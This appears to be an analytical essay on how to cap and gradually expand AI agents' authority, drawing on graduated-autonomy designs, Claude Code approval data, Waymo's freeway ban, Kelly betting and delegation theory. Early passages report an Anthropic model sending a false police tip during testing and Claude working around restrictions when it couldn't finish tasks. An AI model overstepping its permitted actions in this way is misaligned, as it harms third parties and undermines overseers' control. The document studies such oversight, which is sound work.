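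A business that uses an agent to file forms can't block all form submissions, but it could allow them only on named sites and cap the number per day. An insurance broker's agent might be allowed to submit 50 applications a day to eight insurers and nothing to anyone else. This would prevent the agent from submitting police tips, although it could still put false information in an application.

Anthropic's instructions listed forbidden actions and so allowed everything else. A list of permitted actions is safer when its author forgets something. If the broker leaves out a ninth insurer, the agent can't send an application there, and someone will probably notice and add the insurer. But if a list of forbidden actions omits police tips, nobody may notice until the agent has sent one.

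Rules designed mainly to stop attackers could also miss this kind of harm. Podala Narasimha describes Meta's Agents Rule of Two, a guideline based on the idea that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: untrusted material, access to sensitive data or powers, and the ability to communicate with outsiders or change something. Removing any one of them greatly limits what an attacker can do. The model in Philadelphia read unfamiliar pages and could send forms, but it probably had no sensitive access. If so, it would have satisfied the guideline and could still have sent the false tip.

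Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. This is plausible for the Philadelphia case, because the tip went to spam, but a detective could have spent days on a more convincing tip. Much of the harm would then have fallen on the police and the victim's family. A company that sets permissions according to its own possible losses will therefore tend to make them too loose.

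A Korean summary of Anthropic's findings, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that in most cases Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks it could probably have avoided some of the failures by stating the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries more clearly. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers that detect unwanted behaviour.

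Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". If the block works, it prevents the tests from affecting outside websites. It also means the tests can't show how Anthropic's models behave on the live websites where customers will use them.

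## How do AI agents' limits rise and fall with their record?

Most caps that companies put on AI agents stay fixed until someone changes them. Several designs published since 2025 would turn these caps into graduated limits.

### What an agent has to show

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give the most exact promotion rule. Their agent starts by observing how a professional works. It then writes drafts in isolation and a person reviews all of them. At the next level it prepares real outputs, which a person approves before they take effect, and at the top level it acts alone while software monitors it. The first move, from observing to drafting, needs only a person's permission. For the later moves, the rule divides the agent's work on one skill into consecutive batches and calculates the correction rate, the share of outputs in each batch that a person had to correct.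 The agent moves up only if all of these hold:

- its correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier
- its correction rate is at or below a fixed ceiling
- enough of its outputs pass a quality score, if the company has a validated way of scoring them
- a person authorises the promotion.

Suppose the retailer's agent drafts refunds in batches of 100, and the ceiling is 3 per cent. Staff correct 9 drafts in the first batch, then 6, 4 and 2. The latest rate is below both the ceiling and the first batch's 9 per cent, so a manager may promote the agent. A second agent needs one correction in every batch. Its record is better, but it fails the first condition because its correction rate has not fallen. An agent that needed no corrections three batches ago can't pass, because its rate can't fall below zero. A company that adopts the rule should probably drop the first condition for agents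 already well below the ceiling. It also has to choose the ceiling and the batch size, for which Weber and Taneja give no values.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25 per cent of the score, efficiency for 15, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20 each. Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests.

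| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | – | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies sent for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with review only afterwards |

The agent must stay above the entry score for the whole 50-action window. It keeps its tier until its score falls out of the range, so an agent whose score hovers around 71 doesn't move up and down every few minutes.

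A weighted average can hide a serious weakness. An agent that scores 100 on everything except safety, where it scores 50, gets 90 overall and would count as trusted. AWS therefore adds a separate minimum for safety, though it doesn't say what the minimum should be. Human judgement also affects the score. If operators reject 30 per cent of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score can't exceed 70.

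An agent on probation can only read and list, so it earns write permission through a record of reading. This resembles the bank customer who pays off small bills and then receives a large credit line. Weber and Taneja's agent drafts the same refunds it will later pay, so its record is more relevant evidence. The AWS window is also short for a busy agent. The retailer's agent issues 50 refunds in about three hours, and those hours may include no customers who try to trick it.

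*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes four levels of autonomy. At "shadow" the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At "assist" a person approves each draft, at "autonomous-sampled" the agent acts and a person checks a sample, and at "full" the company only audits afterwards. The paper doesn't specify what results should move an agent between levels, except that a severe decline should lead to demotion. It suggests judging a pilot mainly by how long the agent takes to reach full autonomy, with a check on how often it gets worse or has to be rolled back. Managers judged that way would have a reason to promote agents early.

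Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates based on testing rather than an agent's working record. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The levels run from 1, where the user directs all the work, to 5, where the user can only watch or switch the agent off. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays within the level claimed, and the outside body would run its own tests. In one suggested test, the agent first attempts tasks alone, and evaluators then gradually add human help until it reaches a chosen success rate. Good performance after certification wouldn't raise an agent's level, but the agent would need a new certificate if its model, tools or working environment changed.

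### One skill or the whole agent

Larsen and Moghaddam set trust separately for each skill. In their example, a sales agent assesses potential customers with full autonomy but only drafts its moves in contract negotiations. Weber and Taneja also promote an agent one skill at a time, while AWS gives the whole agent one score.

A single overall score can give an agent permissions its record doesn't support. Suppose 48 of an agent's last 50 actions were address changes, all correct, and the other two were refunds, both wrong. Its accuracy is 96 per cent. If it scores 100 on everything else, its total is 99, and it qualifies for full access, including refunds.

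Separate records avoid this but take longer to build. If two in every 50 actions are refunds, the agent needs 1,250 actions to build a record of 50 refunds. A skill can also be too broad a category, since a good record with 10-dollar refunds is weak evidence about 500-dollar ones. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their check covers the skill and not the content of each action. They would require human approval for some actions, such as refunds above a threshold, whatever the agent's level.

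When one agent delegates an action to another, AWS gives the action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain, so an agent on probation can't get a trusted agent to pay a refund on its behalf.

An agent's record may stop being relevant when its developer changes the agent. AWS retests an agent whenever someone changes its prompt, configuration or tools, and a single unauthorised tool call in the adversarial tests blocks the release. But AWS doesn't say whether a version that passes keeps the old version's tier. Feng and colleagues would require renewal, with a faster procedure for minor updates.

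### Who promotes, and how demotion works

Weber and Taneja, like Larsen and Moghaddam, let only a person promote an agent but allow software to demote it. Demoting an agent late can do more harm than promoting one late. A faulty agent may issue another 400 bad refunds if the retailer demotes it a day late, whereas a day's delay in promoting a good agent means staff spend another day approving refunds. AWS's rules don't require a person to authorise a promotion, although a person could set the thresholds high enough to make promotions rare.

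Larsen and Moghaddam, like AWS, enforce an agent's level with controls outside the agent. They also bar AI agents from changing the trust settings, while AWS hides most of the tools that a tier forbids.

If an agent's safety score falls below the minimum or software detects an injected instruction, AWS immediately demotes the agent and restores the last version known to be stable. Weber and Taneja's agent loses a level when its correction rate passes a threshold or when its inputs look too unfamiliar. They use a rate so that one ordinary error doesn't cause a demotion.

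The correction rate becomes less reliable once an agent acts alone. Suppose 6 per cent of its refunds are wrong, but staff check only a tenth of them. Staff will correct about 0.6 per cent of all refunds, so a rate calculated over every refund will never reach a demotion threshold of 3 per cent. The retailer should calculate the rate from a random sample that staff have checked. Even then, a low rate may mean reviewers have stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional test cases to find out whether reviewers are still checking. AWS plants cases with known answers to test the agent itself.

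Corrections can increase even when the agent hasn't got worse. If the retailer tightens its refund policy on Monday, staff will correct an agent that still follows Friday's policy perfectly. Weber and Taneja distinguish such a policy change from a fault in the agent and from a change in how the company scores outputs. A demotion may still prevent losses while the retailer updates the agent, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the agent has lost the skill.

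Under Weber and Taneja's rule, a demoted agent must meet every promotion condition again and get a new authorisation to regain a level. One condition is improvement, and because the rule may compare the agent with its own worst batch, an agent that has just failed can meet this condition more easily than one that was always good. In AWS's design, a demoted agent has to stay above the entry score for another full window. Both rules give a demoted agent a way back, which few bettors with reduced stake factors seem to get in practice.

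### Whether the rules work

Nobody has published field evidence that any of these four designs reduces losses.

| Design | Trust attaches to | Who can promote | Test of the promotion or certification rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Each skill | A person, once the record qualifies | None; a small pilot measured output quality |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Each skill | A person | None; a position paper |
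| AWS | The whole agent | Software, by score | No results reported |
| Feng and colleagues | The agent in a given environment | An outside certifier | None; a proposal |

In Weber and Taneja's pilot, one language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and another graded the answers. The average grade was 0.717 out of 1 when the answering model could only search a collection of professional material, and 0.957 after the researchers turned that material into explicit guidance on method and style. Some of this increase is expected, because the grades rewarded answers that followed the professional's method and style. The average fell to 0.930 when the prompts moved to a new topic, and returned to 0.957 with a different way of generating answers. The pilot had no confidence intervals, and no agent in it earned or lost a level.

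*Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts its own autonomy according to a developer's feedback over many sessions. An earlier survey of 21 software engineers found that they were frustrated with setting autonomy by hand and that their preferences changed over time. Such an agent may fit its user's wishes better than a fixed setting does. But it gains autonomy as the user becomes comfortable with it, and the user may become comfortable without good evidence that it is competent.

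### Do users respond to evidence or to habit?

Developers already loosen agents' limits informally as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asked the user before each action but let users approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

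Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. Its own staff seem to have intervened less because Claude Code's results improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The figures for customers are harder to interpret. The data on automatic approval covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted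 Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns and that the rate was stable over time. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, since the average can stay stable even if individual users change as they gain experience.

Watching an agent and interrupting it also works better in programming than in many other jobs, because a developer can often undo a bad edit. Interrupting an agent just after it has paid a refund may be too late.

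Later data give more support to the idea that users approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. That rate alone is weak evidence of habit, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

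The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. Even so, the first 50 requests seem unlikely to have given anyone a good reason to approve an obviously dangerous command. Users seem to pay more attention to larger questions, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

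In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about their use of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. Among the other developers it was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

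In the survey, autonomy also depended much more on the developer than on the work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1 per cent. If developers relied on an agent's record in each activity, one might expect activities to explain more. But agents may also perform better for some developers than for others, and about 70 per cent of the variation remained unexplained. The developers reported their own behaviour and weren't a representative sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide to developers in general.

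Anthropic has responded to careless approval by relying less on human approval. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. It stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. A new user's agent now starts with freedom that many earlier users granted only after hundreds of sessions. That freedom is based on tests across many people, not on the agent's record with that user. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to grant it, since it says business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

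Claude Code's auto mode has a simple demotion rule. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if it can't make progress. Users may approve almost anything, although a run of blocked actions might make them more alert.

The developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues also said what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of their answers they asked for agents they could restrict, observe or reverse. A well-designed cap may therefore make people more willing to delegate.

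### Driverless cars in California

California has permitted driverless cars in stages for years. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the current steps. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and may then apply to offer a commercial service. Ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage.

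The mileage is only a minimum. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) explains that the company must also submit a safety case backed by evidence in at least 14 areas. The DMV must then find that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. The state combines a fixed test with an official's judgement, much as Weber and Taneja do. Companies must also get a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including a change in the days of operation, and meet new mileage and evidence requirements each time, which is stricter than AWS's tests of a new agent version.

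Waymo, California's largest robotaxi company, began this process under earlier rules. According to the California DMV, it has been allowed to test with a safety driver since 2014 and received a driverless testing permit in October 2018, before it obtained a deployment permit. The state also expanded Waymo's territory in stages. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* describes a November 2025 expansion beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles. Waymo still needed approval from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, to carry passengers in San Diego.

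Waymo withdrew robotaxis from freeways in 2026, as Curry reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It later resumed freeway service, but its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, and a video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

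The DMV could limit the demotion to freeways because it can restrict how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. A single score for all of Waymo's driving might have led to a worse decision. Waymo's overall crash record is good by its own analysis, so a score based on that record could have kept the cars on freeways despite the construction-zone fault. A low enough score could have taken them off city streets where the fault might not matter.

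Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order applied only to California. The cars are connected exposures, since software that misreads a construction zone near San Francisco will probably misread one in Phoenix. If a company finds that one copy of an AI agent has a faulty skill, it should restrict that skill in every copy, including those that haven't yet made a mistake.

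The order came only after repeated incidents, so it was slower than the automatic demotions in the AI designs. A regulator would find automatic demotion harder to arrange because it may learn of an incident from a company's report or a passer-by's video. Waymo could build a faster rule into its own software, for example by closing freeways to the whole fleet as soon as one car enters a work zone.

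Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026) reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo proves that it has fixed the problems. This condition is more useful than another fixed number of miles, since 50,000 uneventful freeway miles might include few construction zones. Waymo could stage such zones on a closed track and show how its cars respond. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order also covers the company's driverless testing permit. Waymo would therefore probably have to put safety drivers back in the cars, as it did when it started in 2014, to gather evidence on the state's public freeways.

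## How large should a limit be when competence is uncertain?

A simple calculation suggests that a principal should give an agent either no authority or as much as possible. Suppose an AI agent buys goods for a shop to resell. A good agent earns 10 cents on each dollar it spends, and a bad one loses 20 cents. If the shop thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent is good, it expects to make 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 cents per dollar. Spending up to a limit of 1,000 dollars would then earn 25 dollars on average, and spending up to a limit of 100,000 dollars would earn 2,500 dollars. If the chance is only 60 per cent, the shop expects to lose 2 cents per dollar, and the best limit is zero.

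In this calculation, the best limit is the highest available if the chance of a good agent is above two thirds, and the lowest if it is below. This result depends on gains and losses growing in proportion to the limit, and on the shop caring only about the average outcome.

Gains often grow more slowly than the limit because good opportunities run out. The agent may find bargains for its first 10,000 dollars and mediocre goods for the next 10,000. Similarly, each extra dollar of credit card limit tends to earn a bank less than the one before. But an intermediate limit can make sense even when opportunities don't run out.

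### The risk of ruin

A company that stakes all its money whenever the odds are favourable will almost certainly go broke. For example, if each bet has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it, a company that stakes everything ten times in a row ends with 6.2 times its starting money on average. But this average comes from a 0.6 per cent chance of ending with 1,024 times as much, and in the other 99.4 per cent of cases the company has nothing.

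The Kelly criterion, a rule well known to gamblers and investors, instead picks the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. Let p be the chance of winning and f the fraction of its money that the company stakes. A win multiplies its money by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the average growth rate per bet is

G(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

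Growth is fastest where the slope of G is zero:

p ÷ (1 + f) = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − f)

Solving for f gives 2p − 1. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, the company should stake 20 per cent of its money on each bet, and its money then grows by about 2 per cent per bet. A stake of 10 per cent still gives growth of 1.5 per cent. If it stakes 40 per cent, the company slowly loses money even though every bet is in its favour.

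The company rarely knows p. If it has seen 6 successes in 10 attempts, the raw estimate is 0.6 and the Kelly stake is 20 per cent. But ten attempts are little evidence. If the company started with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its estimate after those attempts is (6 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 7/12, and the stake falls to 16.7 per cent. With 60 successes in 100, the success rate is the same, but the stake rises to 19.6 per cent because there is more evidence.

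*Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) showed that bettors who put a raw estimate into the Kelly formula should reduce the resulting stake. Suppose the true chance is 60 per cent, but the company is equally likely to estimate it at 50 or 70. It stakes nothing when its estimate is 50, but when its estimate is 70 it stakes 40 per cent of its money and slowly loses. If it always halved the Kelly stake, it would bet 20 per cent in the second case and its money would grow by 2 per cent per bet. The paper found that reduced stakes also did better in a simulation and on tennis betting data.

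The blog post *Never Go Full Kelly* draws on this work to explain why betting too much does more harm than betting too little by the same amount. Some gamblers always bet half the Kelly stake, but the author points out in the comments that the argument supports a reduction that varies with the bettor's uncertainty. A company that has already lowered its estimate from 0.6 to 7/12 because of uncertainty shouldn't cut the stake again for the same reason.

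AI agents usually earn a little on each task and occasionally lose a lot, so they seldom face even-money bets. If success earns 10 cents per dollar at risk and failure loses the whole dollar, the Kelly stake is p − (1 − p) ÷ 0.1, where p is the probability of success. A failure rate of 5 per cent gives a stake of 45 per cent of the company's money, a rate of 8 per cent gives 12 per cent, and a rate above about 9 per cent gives zero. The right limit can therefore depend heavily on a small failure rate that the company has measured only roughly.

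The risk of ruin can't explain most caps on AI agents. Under the Kelly criterion, a retailer with 10 million dollars could stake 1.67 million on the even-money bet with 6 successes in 10, so 50-dollar refunds won't bankrupt it. The Kelly stake is more useful as a limit on the total of all connected exposures. If five copies of one model each control a sixth of a company's money and fail at the same time, the company loses five sixths of it.

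### Paying for trials out of past success

A small limit can also be worth an expected loss if it lets the principal learn whether the agent is good. In the opening example, the shop expects to lose 2 cents per dollar when the agent has a 60 per cent chance of being good. Suppose a 1,000-dollar trial, which loses 20 dollars on average, would reveal whether the agent is good. If it is, the shop can then let it spend 100,000 dollars and earn 10,000. Before the trial, the shop has a 60 per cent chance of reaching this second stage, so its expected gain from that stage is 6,000 dollars.

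This argument is weaker when the agent has a 75 per cent chance of being good. The shop then expects a profit even during the trial, so a large trial should earn more than a small one, and the shop learns just as much from either. Unless it is worried about ruin or can't afford a large loss, the shop has no reason to start small just to learn whether the agent is good.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked out how much a company can experiment if it can't afford a large loss at any point. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. Wu and colleagues add a safe default and require total reward to always stay above a fixed share of what the default would have earned. Their example is a company that wants to try new versions of its web page without losing more than 10 per cent of its revenue.

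Suppose the safe method earns 1 per task and the company must keep at least 90 per cent of that. Its budget for trials is

budget = total earned − 0.9 × number of tasks

Each safe task adds 0.1 to the budget, and a trial that earns nothing uses up 0.9. After 100 safe tasks the budget is 10, enough for 11 such trials. If the company runs all 11, it has earned 100 on 111 tasks, just above the required 99.9, and a twelfth failure would break the rule.

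The company can allow more trials as it learns. Wu and colleagues calculate a plausible range for each option's average reward. Their algorithm picks the option with the highest upper end, then uses the lower ends to check whether the budget allows another trial. If it doesn't, the algorithm uses the safe method. Once the lower end for a new option reaches 0.5, each trial takes at most 0.4 from the budget, so 100 safe tasks allow 25 trials. Once it reaches 0.9, trials no longer use up the budget.

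A company could also build up its whole budget first and experiment afterwards, but this wastes much more reward because it delays the discovery of better options. With Wu and colleagues' algorithm, the reward a company forgoes because of the rule is roughly inversely proportional to the permitted loss, so a company that tolerates a 5 per cent loss forgoes about twice as much as one that tolerates 10 per cent. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

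The guarantee holds only with high probability, and it covers average rewards rather than actual takings, which bad luck could push below 90 per cent. The company must also know the worst possible result of a trial. If a wrong refund loses 9 instead of earning nothing, one trial uses up 9.9, so 100 safe tasks allow only one trial.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when each action affects later ones, the safe method may not restore the budget immediately either. For example, if an agent fills a shop with the wrong stock and the staff take over again, they may need weeks to sell it before profits return to normal.

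### An agent that wants something else

So far, the agent may be incompetent but it has no aims of its own. In 1984, the economist Bengt Holmström studied the opposite case, an agent that knows exactly what the principal should do but wants something slightly different. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out the standard version. The best action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows where it is. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the best one. The agent always wants an action higher than the best one by b, its bias.

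Suppose the right advertising budget for a product is somewhere between 0 and 100,000 dollars, and an agent always wants to spend 10,000 more than is right. On the 0-to-1 scale, b is 0.1. With a cap c, the agent takes its preferred action until it reaches the cap. The principal's average loss is

b² × (c − b) + ((1 − c)³ + b³) ÷ 3

The first term covers the cases where the agent stays under the cap and overspends by b, and the second covers the cases where the cap holds it back. As the cap rises, the loss changes at a rate of b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The best cap is therefore 90,000 dollars. It holds the agent back when the right budget is above 80,000 dollars, and it equals the average right budget in those cases.

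| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss if the principal picks 0.5 without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |

If the bias is one half or more, the principal does best by ignoring the agent and choosing 0.5. If the bias is smaller, letting the agent choose any action up to the cap does at least as well as any other set of permitted actions.

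In this model, the agent has perfect skill, and the cap depends only on its bias. If a company proves that its advertising agent forecasts sales very well, that may justify letting the agent decide at all. It doesn't justify raising the cap from 80,000 to 90,000 dollars, because forecasting skill doesn't show whether the agent is biased toward overspending. To raise the cap, the company needs evidence that the agent's aims are closer to its own.

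A more skilled agent can leave the principal worse off. Anesi and Seidmann show that whenever delegation is worthwhile in Holmström's model, the principal could do better with some less expert agent that has the same bias. This agent can't distinguish certain cases near the point where the cap takes effect, so it takes the same compromise action in all of them, and the principal can choose that action to its own advantage. The result gives no reason to prefer less expert agents in general, because the principal gains only when the agent's ignorance is about those cases.

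The effect of uncertainty on the cap depends on what the principal doesn't know. If the right advertising budget is between 20,000 and 80,000 dollars, the best cap for an agent that wants to spend 10,000 too much is 70,000. If the range widens to between 0 and 100,000, the best cap rises to 90,000, because the agent's knowledge is more useful.

Uncertainty about the agent's bias lowers the best cap. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want 10,000 or 40,000 dollars too much. If its bias were known to be 25,000 dollars, the average of the two, the best cap would be 75,000 dollars. When the bias is uncertain, the best cap is about 71,000 dollars, because losses grow with the square of the bias and the larger possible bias therefore counts for more.

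A principal might instead offer a choice of limits and infer the agent's bias from what it picks. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, found that this doesn't help if the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough, as it does when losses are squared. The principal should then give every agent the same cap. If large errors matter less, the principal can gain by offering one range of moderate actions and another that includes more extreme actions but has a gap in the middle. The less biased agent picks the range with the gap because it is willing to use the low actions as well as the high ones.

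### When the principal has no reliable probabilities

Holmström's result assumes that every action between 0 and 1 is equally likely to be right. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example where a cap isn't the best rule. Suppose the right advertising budget is either 40,000 or 90,000 dollars, and the agent always wants to spend 10,000 more than that. If the company permits only those two amounts, the agent picks the right one each time. Under a cap of 90,000, it would spend 50,000 when 40,000 is right.

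Jia then supposes that the principal knows the average of the possible situations but not how likely each one is, and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. The best rule is to draw a cap at random, announce it, and let the agent choose freely below it. This protects the principal because no single set of circumstances is the worst for every cap it might draw. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that when the principal knows nothing about the probabilities, the best rule usually permits a fixed default action and, after a gap, a range with random limits. A principal that knows the probabilities gains nothing by choosing between caps at random, so a company with good records of past budgets has little use for these rules.

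Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Capital Budgeting*, derive a fixed spending cap without using probabilities. A manager knows how profitable a project is but also enjoys running a big one. Headquarters knows only the extremes, and it wants to minimise its greatest possible regret, meaning the profit it loses compared with what it could have earned had it known everything. The best cap is

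cap = K × α ÷ (α + β)

where K is the money available, α is the most profit each dollar could earn, and β is the most that each dollar of overspending could lose. Suppose headquarters has 100,000 dollars, a dollar could earn 50 cents of profit, and a useless project could lose the whole dollar. The cap is then 33,333 dollars. If the project is useless, headquarters loses 33,333. If it is excellent, headquarters misses 50 cents on each of the remaining 66,667 dollars, which is also 33,333.

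This gives an intermediate limit even when gains and losses are proportional to the stake. If the manager cares enough about profit that they would never accept a loss of more than 25 cents per dollar, the cap rises to 66,667 dollars. An AI agent with the right aims but poor judgement could still put money into a worthless project, so its principal should set the cap assuming a loss of the full dollar.

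The formula ignores how likely the extremes are. If headquarters can imagine a project that earns $9 of profit per dollar, the cap becomes $90,000, even if such a project is very unlikely. The formula therefore suits a principal that can put sensible bounds on its gains but can't judge their probabilities.

Hu and colleagues also let headquarters pay the manager to spend less. Suppose the best project would double the money, and the manager might value each dollar spent as much as a dollar of profit. On a 100,000-dollar budget, payments let headquarters raise the best cap from 50,000 to about 65,000 and reduce its greatest regret from 50,000 to about 35,000. The manager receives about 20,000 for spending nothing, and the payment falls to zero at the cap. If the manager wants a big project strongly enough, such payments cost too much to help. They also wouldn't restrain an AI agent that doesn't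 value money.

### Budgets that change over time

A principal that deals with the same agent repeatedly can let earlier results determine later limits. Guo (2016), in *Dynamic delegation of experimentation*, considers an agent that runs an uncertain project and values successes more than the principal does, so it wants to continue for longer. The agent also has a private opinion of how promising the project is.

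Guo describes the best rule as a sliding deadline. Suppose a good project succeeds about once every 5 weeks and a bad one about once every 20. The principal starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the project is good, and will stop it if that chance falls to 20 per cent. Without a success, that happens after about nine weeks. Each success raises the chance that the project is good and extends the deadline by about nine weeks.

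The agent can't get a later deadline by claiming to be confident. The deadline doesn't restrict a pessimistic agent, which will give up before then, though still later than the principal would like. The most optimistic agents have to stop too soon, even when their optimism is justified.

Lipnowski and Ramos (2020), in *Repeated delegation*, study a principal who relies on an agent to judge a stream of separate projects, although the agent would like to adopt them all. The principal rewards restraint now by allowing some bad projects later. This gives the agent a reason to turn down a bad project today, because adopting it uses up part of an allowance that the agent could have used later. A daily cap that resets at midnight gives no such reason, since an agent that uses little of it on Monday gets nothing extra on Tuesday.

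The principal can't promise unlimited rewards, because once it had promised the agent too many bad projects, it would do better to stop delegating. In the best arrangements that Lipnowski and Ramos find, the agent loses autonomy over time. This is the reverse of promotion schemes for AI agents, where a good record earns more freedom. They differ because the agent's preferences here are already known and never improve, so a good record gives the principal no new reason to trust it. The budget restrains only an agent that cares about future projects. An AI agent that handles each task without regard to the next would use up the budget.

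### When no single decision matters much

In *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if each decision has so little effect that people care only about an AI system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Developers can then correct mistakes as they appear and don't have to foresee them all. When circumstances change, the system may perform badly for a while, but it adapts before the losses become serious.

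Christiano's formal version uses a bound ρ on the harm from one decision and a delay k, the number of decisions before the system can learn from its latest results. Over T decisions, the aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that has the right aims, to the order of

ρ × k × √T

The product ρ × k is the harm the system can do before retraining. It has the same form as the worst-loss calculation for the refund agent, with the time to retrain in place of the time to notice a fault. A cap on each action lowers ρ, and faster feedback lowers k.

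Because the total grows with the square root of T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. With a cap of 50 dollars and a delay of 20 decisions, and ignoring the formula's unknown constant, the average shortfall is 10 dollars after 10,000 decisions and 1 dollar after a million. But if the retailer needs two days, or 800 refunds, to retrain its agent, the formula guarantees an average loss below the full 50 dollars only after 640,000 refunds. Actual results could be much better, but the example shows that a small cap gives little assurance when feedback is slow.

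The argument works only if people can tell good decisions from bad ones and train the system accordingly. Christiano regards this as the main difficulty and isolates the low-stakes case to work on it. People also have to notice a mistake before retraining can correct it, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip that its model had sent.

Another assumption is that retraining works quickly enough. Mathematicians can prove bounds on how quickly it works for simpler learning problems, but not for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks because the experiments he knows of broadly agree with the theory. A reader's later review on the same page argues that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, although without a formal proof.

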